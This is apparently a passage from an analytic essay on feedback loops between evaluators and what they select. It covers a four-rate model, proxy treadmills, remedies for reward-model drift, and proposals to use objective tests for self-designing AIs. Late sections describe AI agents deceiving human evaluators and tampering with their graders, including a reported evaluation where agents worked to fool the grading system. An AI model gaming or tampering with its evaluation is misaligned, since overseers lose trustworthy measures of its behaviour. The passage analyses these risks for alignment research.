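This suggests that anchors matter, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because a researcher can complete a loop between two networks in days, while one with readers takes months and one with peahens takes generations. Nobody has followed a complete loop with living evaluators for long enough to see whether it runs away, so the lack of runaway examples is weak evidence that such loops are safer.

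### A model with four rates

A small model can show how coupling and anchors combine. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any of the eight cases. Let $z$ be how far the trait is from where it would rest without feedback, and let $y$ be the same for the criterion. In each round they change by

$$\Delta z = s\,y - k\,z \qquad\qquad \Delta y = g\,z - m\,y$$

The criterion raises the trait at rate $s$, and outside pressure pulls the trait back at rate $k$. The trait raises the criterion at rate $g$, and outside pressure pulls the criterion back at rate $m$. (Here $s$ is a rate, not the selection gradient in Lande's equations.)

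With the criterion held at 1, the trait would settle at $s/k$, and with the trait held at 1, the criterion would settle at $g/m$. One trip round the loop therefore multiplies a deviation by $(s/k)(g/m)$. For small rates, the loop runs away when this product exceeds 1, that is, when $sg > km$.

With $s = g = 0.2$, $k = 0.1$ and $m = 0.3$, $sg$ is 0.04, which is greater than $km$ at 0.03, so the loop runs away. Halving $g$ reduces $sg$ to 0.02, which is less than $km$, so the loop settles. In the table, an accident has raised the trait by one unit and the criterion hasn't yet moved.

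| Round | Trait, $g=0.2$ | Criterion, $g=0.2$ | Trait, $g=0.1$ | Criterion, $g=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 1.15 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 2.32 | 1.44 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 7.46 | 4.61 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

At the start of the runaway, the trait shrinks for four rounds while the criterion is still catching up. Someone who watched only the trait during those rounds would conclude that the accident was wearing off. The trait doesn't pass its starting value until round 14, after which it doubles about every 30 rounds.

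A loop that settles can still do harm by amplifying a steady bias. Suppose that, instead of a single accident, a small bias pushes the trait up by the same amount every round, as a judge's preference for long answers might. With $g = 0.1$, the trait settles three times as far away as it would without feedback, because that distance is proportional to $1/(1 - sg/km)$.

Since only the product matters, strong coupling in one direction can be safe if coupling in the other direction is weak. People whose taste follows their feed closely can't start a runaway if their clicks don't change the feed. Glickman and Sharot's experiment with sad and happy faces gives rough figures for both directions. The network's bias was about five times that of the people who trained it, and new people took on about 0.7 of the network's bias. The product is about 3.5, well above 1, but nobody has tested whether a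 second round would work like the first.

### What the model leaves out

When all four rates are positive, the model has a single resting point unless $sg = km$. Lande's equations have a line of resting points, because the peahens' preference in his model responds to changes in the ornament, not to its size. The preference therefore stops changing when the ornament does.

The worked peacock example fits the four-rate form with $s = 1/2$, $k = 1/20$, $g = -B/20$ and $m = -B/2$. Because $sg$ equals $km$ for every value of $B$, the test doesn't distinguish a stable population from a runaway one. The outcome instead depends on whether $k + m$ is negative, which gives the familiar threshold of $B = 0.1$.

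The model also puts no limit on how far a trait can go, but real traits have limits. A picture's share of the output can't exceed 100%, and tails can't keep getting longer once they kill every male before he mates. Coupling often weakens near such limits, so a real loop that passes the threshold may settle at an extreme. There can be several extremes, and which one the loop reaches may depend on where it starts, as it did for planes and cats in the retrained generative models.

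Large rates cause a different problem, in which each correction overshoots. This is why the loop failed to settle with the reward model that made answers alternately too long and too short, even though its feedback was negative ($sg < 0$).

### Gaming and the proxy treadmill

The four-rate model does not include cheats. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, focus on gaming. They look for one mechanism behind Goodhart's law and related effects in economics, ecology, neuroscience and AI. In one of their examples, from Hanoi in 1902, French officials paid for dead rats and later for rat tails, and some residents began to farm rats. The case closely resembles the bounty on cobras in colonial India.

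John and colleagues argue that pressure on a proxy arises only when the score has consequences for those it measures and can be raised in ways that don't serve the goal. One company paid its typists by the keystroke, and some reportedly spent their lunch hours tapping a single key. More complex systems probably offer more ways to raise the score without serving the goal, though John and colleagues say nobody has rigorously tested this. Evaluators can rarely avoid the problem by dropping proxies, because they still have to rank candidates and can't observe most goals directly or foresee every consequence.

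Signals can remain useful under pressure. Some are hard to fake because they depend directly on the quality they indicate, as a bird's colour may depend on its metabolism. Others inflate but still rank candidates correctly. If every student's grade rises by five points, an employer who raises the required grade from 70 to 75 will interview the same people as before.

Selection can also act on the evaluator. A firm that rewards its sales staff for making useless phone calls will lose money until someone changes the scheme or the firm goes bankrupt. Such selection keeps the loop from running away only if the market measures something outside it. If customers have themselves come to prefer polished letters, a company that sells them will prosper, and competition won't restrain the loop.

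An evaluator may respond to gaming by revising the proxy, and the candidates then game the new version. Dakota McCoy and David Haig named this cycle the proxy treadmill in 2020. Their main example is early pregnancy. The mother's body used a hormone as a sign that the embryo was viable, and embryos evolved a hormone that mimics it. Over several rounds, mothers required more of the hormone, and embryos produced enormous amounts in a form that lasts longer in the blood.

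John and colleagues list three features of a treadmill: instability, escalation (the amount of the proxy increases), and elaboration (evaluators add or change proxies). The employer would escalate by raising the required grade, and elaborate by adding an interview because coaching had made grades less informative.

### How a treadmill differs from a runaway

John and colleagues treat Fisher's runaway as one kind of treadmill. In their account, a treadmill needs only a conflict of interest between choosy females and poor-quality males, regardless of what links the signal to the preference. The generalisation is useful, but it groups criteria that change for different reasons.

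On a treadmill, the evaluator changes the criterion because the old one no longer serves the goal. If the gaming stopped, the evaluator would have no reason to keep changing it. In Fisher's process, the preference changes because of what it has already selected, and would do so even if every male's tail were an honest signal.

A treadmill and a runaway can look alike in data. Trait and criterion rise together on a treadmill too, and they can even meet the condition $sg > km$ if an increase in either provokes a larger one in the other. Rescoring old work doesn't separate the two cases, since a stricter examiner and a reader whose taste has changed may both mark it down. It is more useful to compare the old and revised criteria against an outside outcome. On a treadmill, the revised criterion should pick candidates from the current group who do better on that outcome than the old criterion's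 picks, but there is no reason to expect this in a runaway.

The difference also affects what to do about the loop. Keeping peahens' preferences constant would stop Fisher's process, but people can still learn to game an examination that doesn't change.

Some cases have features of both. Princeton University tried to curb grade inflation, but no other university followed, students ranked it lower, and it dropped the policy. A peahen that preferred short tails would face a similar problem, because other peahens would reject her short-tailed sons. In each case, an evaluator that is alone in abandoning a poor criterion may do worse than one that keeps it.

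In a commentary published with the article, Heather Browning and Walter Veit doubt that a treadmill must go on forever. In their field, animal welfare, researchers long relied on stress hormones, which reveal little about whether an animal enjoys its life. Browning and Veit expect a few measures covering different aspects of welfare to be stable together, because each has a direct causal link to welfare. This is plausible if the measures fail in different ways. However, critics that learn from the same experience share errors, so adding evaluators doesn't always add much protection.

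Jonathan Bartlett objects that selection can remove a bad proxy but can't invent a better one. The theory therefore doesn't explain where the next proxy comes from. In AI, a person or a language model has to write each new rubric and can introduce a bias that didn't come from the candidates. Bartlett also wants an objective way to identify a system's goal, because without one, an investigator can choose a goal that makes the proxy look like a failure.

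George Ainslie offers a partial answer for people. He proposes that an addictive proxy produces only temporary preferences, while a goal survives them. But if the loop has permanently changed the letter-writer's taste, her love of polish counts as a goal, and the test doesn't identify the most complete runaway as a failure. Her original purpose of getting replies still provides a standard, but users of a recommender system may have no such purpose.

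### Which rate a remedy changes

In the runaway example, $sg$ is only a third larger than $km$, so a modest change to any one rate is enough to make the loop settle. It settles if $k$ rises above 0.133, if $m$ rises above 0.4, or if either $s$ or $g$ falls below 0.15. Most of the remedies proposed in the eight cases make one of these changes, and each has a drawback.

Anchoring raises $k$ or $m$. Including real photographs in every training set raises $k$, and collecting fresh human labels raises $m$. Such data costs money, and an anchor slows good changes as well as bad ones. A company that mixes old letters into every training run, for example, will be slow to drop a fax number that customers no longer want. An anchor that holds only the trait may also leave a strong preference in place, as the predators did in the section on proxy goals in trained systems.

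Decoupling lowers $s$ or $g$. A developer can lower $s$ by giving scores less weight. Similarly, John and colleagues report that in economic models of employment, the best contract ties pay less closely to a measure that workers can distort, which helps explain why so many firms pay fixed wages. But selection also carries useful information, so a company that gives its users' choices half the weight will take longer to learn what they need.

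A developer can lower $g$ by using a judge that shares no weights with the policy, or raters who don't use the assistant. A separate judge costs more to train, and it doesn't get better at judging when the policy learns to write, as the shared model may have in the self-rewarding loop.

Slowing the evaluator, for example by using a delayed copy of a critic or retraining less often, usually lowers $g$ and $m$ together. The ratio of $sg$ to $km$ stays the same, so a loop that was running away still does. Halving both rates in the example lengthens the doubling time from about 30 rounds to 38. The extra time helps if someone uses it to check the results, and slower steps can stop overshooting, but mistakes in a slower evaluator also last longer.

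Penalising an evaluator for holding its criterion raises $m$, as the effort of searching for a mate does for choosy peahens. A developer could imitate this by penalising a reward model for large differences in score unless outside labels support them. But the same penalty applies to accurate preferences. A peahen that correctly favours healthy males still has to search for them, and if the penalty is large enough, selection will favour females that don't choose at all. In the peacock models, a small penalty could also produce enormous swings instead of a stable population.

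### The risk of freezing a mistake

Freezing the criterion decouples it completely. With $g$ at zero, there is no loop to run away, but any mistake in the criterion will remain.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, examine this trade-off for an AI agent that must choose between completing its task and following a rule of conduct. The agent learns from experience how often people reward each choice. An agent with a hard prohibition is the extreme case, because it starts out so sure that no amount of experience can change its behaviour.

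The same arithmetic applies to an evaluator. Suppose a rater starts out as sure that blunt letters fail as if she had seen 100 fail. After seeing 100 succeed, she expects half of all blunt letters to succeed. If she had started as though she had seen 10,000 fail, she would expect only about 1% to succeed. If her criterion were frozen, she would still expect none to succeed.

Her firmness is harmful if blunt letters really work, but it would protect her if a vendor had picked those 100 successes to win her over. No level of firmness resists misleading evidence without also resisting good evidence. Brennan and colleagues find that the choice of level depends on how much harm one violation could do and how confidently designers can specify the right conduct in advance. They also find that a learner with limited memory more easily loses what people taught it when it later trains in a setting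 that rewards only finishing the task.

### Objective tests for AIs that design their successors

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) considers a future in which AI systems design their own successors and people allocate computing power among them. An AI's fitness is the amount of computing power its descendants receive. Harris tentatively suggests capping this allocation and basing it on objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgment.

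The case for objective tests rests on a simple model of deception. In this model, an AI's fitness is the sum of what it earns by real capability and what it earns by deceiving its human evaluators, and its successors inherit the two independently. Suppose two lines of AIs each earn 10 for capability, and one also earns 3 for deception. The deceptive line multiplies by 13 in each generation and the other by 10, so if they start out equally common, the deceivers outnumber the others by about 190 to 1 after 20 generations. A test that involves no human judgment would not reward deceiving people.

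A biological mutation usually changes little, but an AI might design a successor quite unlike itself, with no guarantee that it will be better. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness is bounded and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself, so it preserves a good design even if all its siblings are worse. Without a bound, a new design can be so fit that its offspring far outnumber all earlier locked copies, even though many of those offspring are useless. Useless programs could then keep reappearing in large numbers.

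In the four-rate model, an objective test sets $g$ to zero because an AI's output can't change what the test rewards. Such a test would prevent the drift found in people who rate AI assistants. Harris's theorems don't address this drift, because fitness is a fixed function in their model and neither people nor AIs respond to each other's behaviour. That model therefore describes exploitation of a fixed evaluator and can't show whether human judgment would run away.

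The argument against human judgment also applies to tests, because Harris's proof doesn't depend on how the second part of the fitness is earned. If an AI can gain points by tampering with an automated test, the same proof implies that selection will maximise tampering. A bound on fitness doesn't prevent this, because the result about deception already assumes a bound. Harris accepts that objective tests would still allow reward hacking and claims only that they would remove the reward for deceiving people.

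Brennan and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026 that gave about 1,200 AI agents each a cybersecurity task. According to an independent investigation they cite, much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. The episode shows that a capable system can still find something to attack when people are removed from the grading. It doesn't show what selection would do, because nobody was using the scores to choose which AIs would reproduce.

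The proposal is most convincing where a machine can check the goal itself, as with a mathematical proof, and the testers can keep the AIs away from the checker. An adviser's frankness is harder to test this way. A test with a maximum score may also stop separating the best candidates once they all reach it. People would then have to choose a new test, which brings back human judgment. But choosing a test occasionally would give AIs fewer opportunities to influence that judgment than having people score every system.
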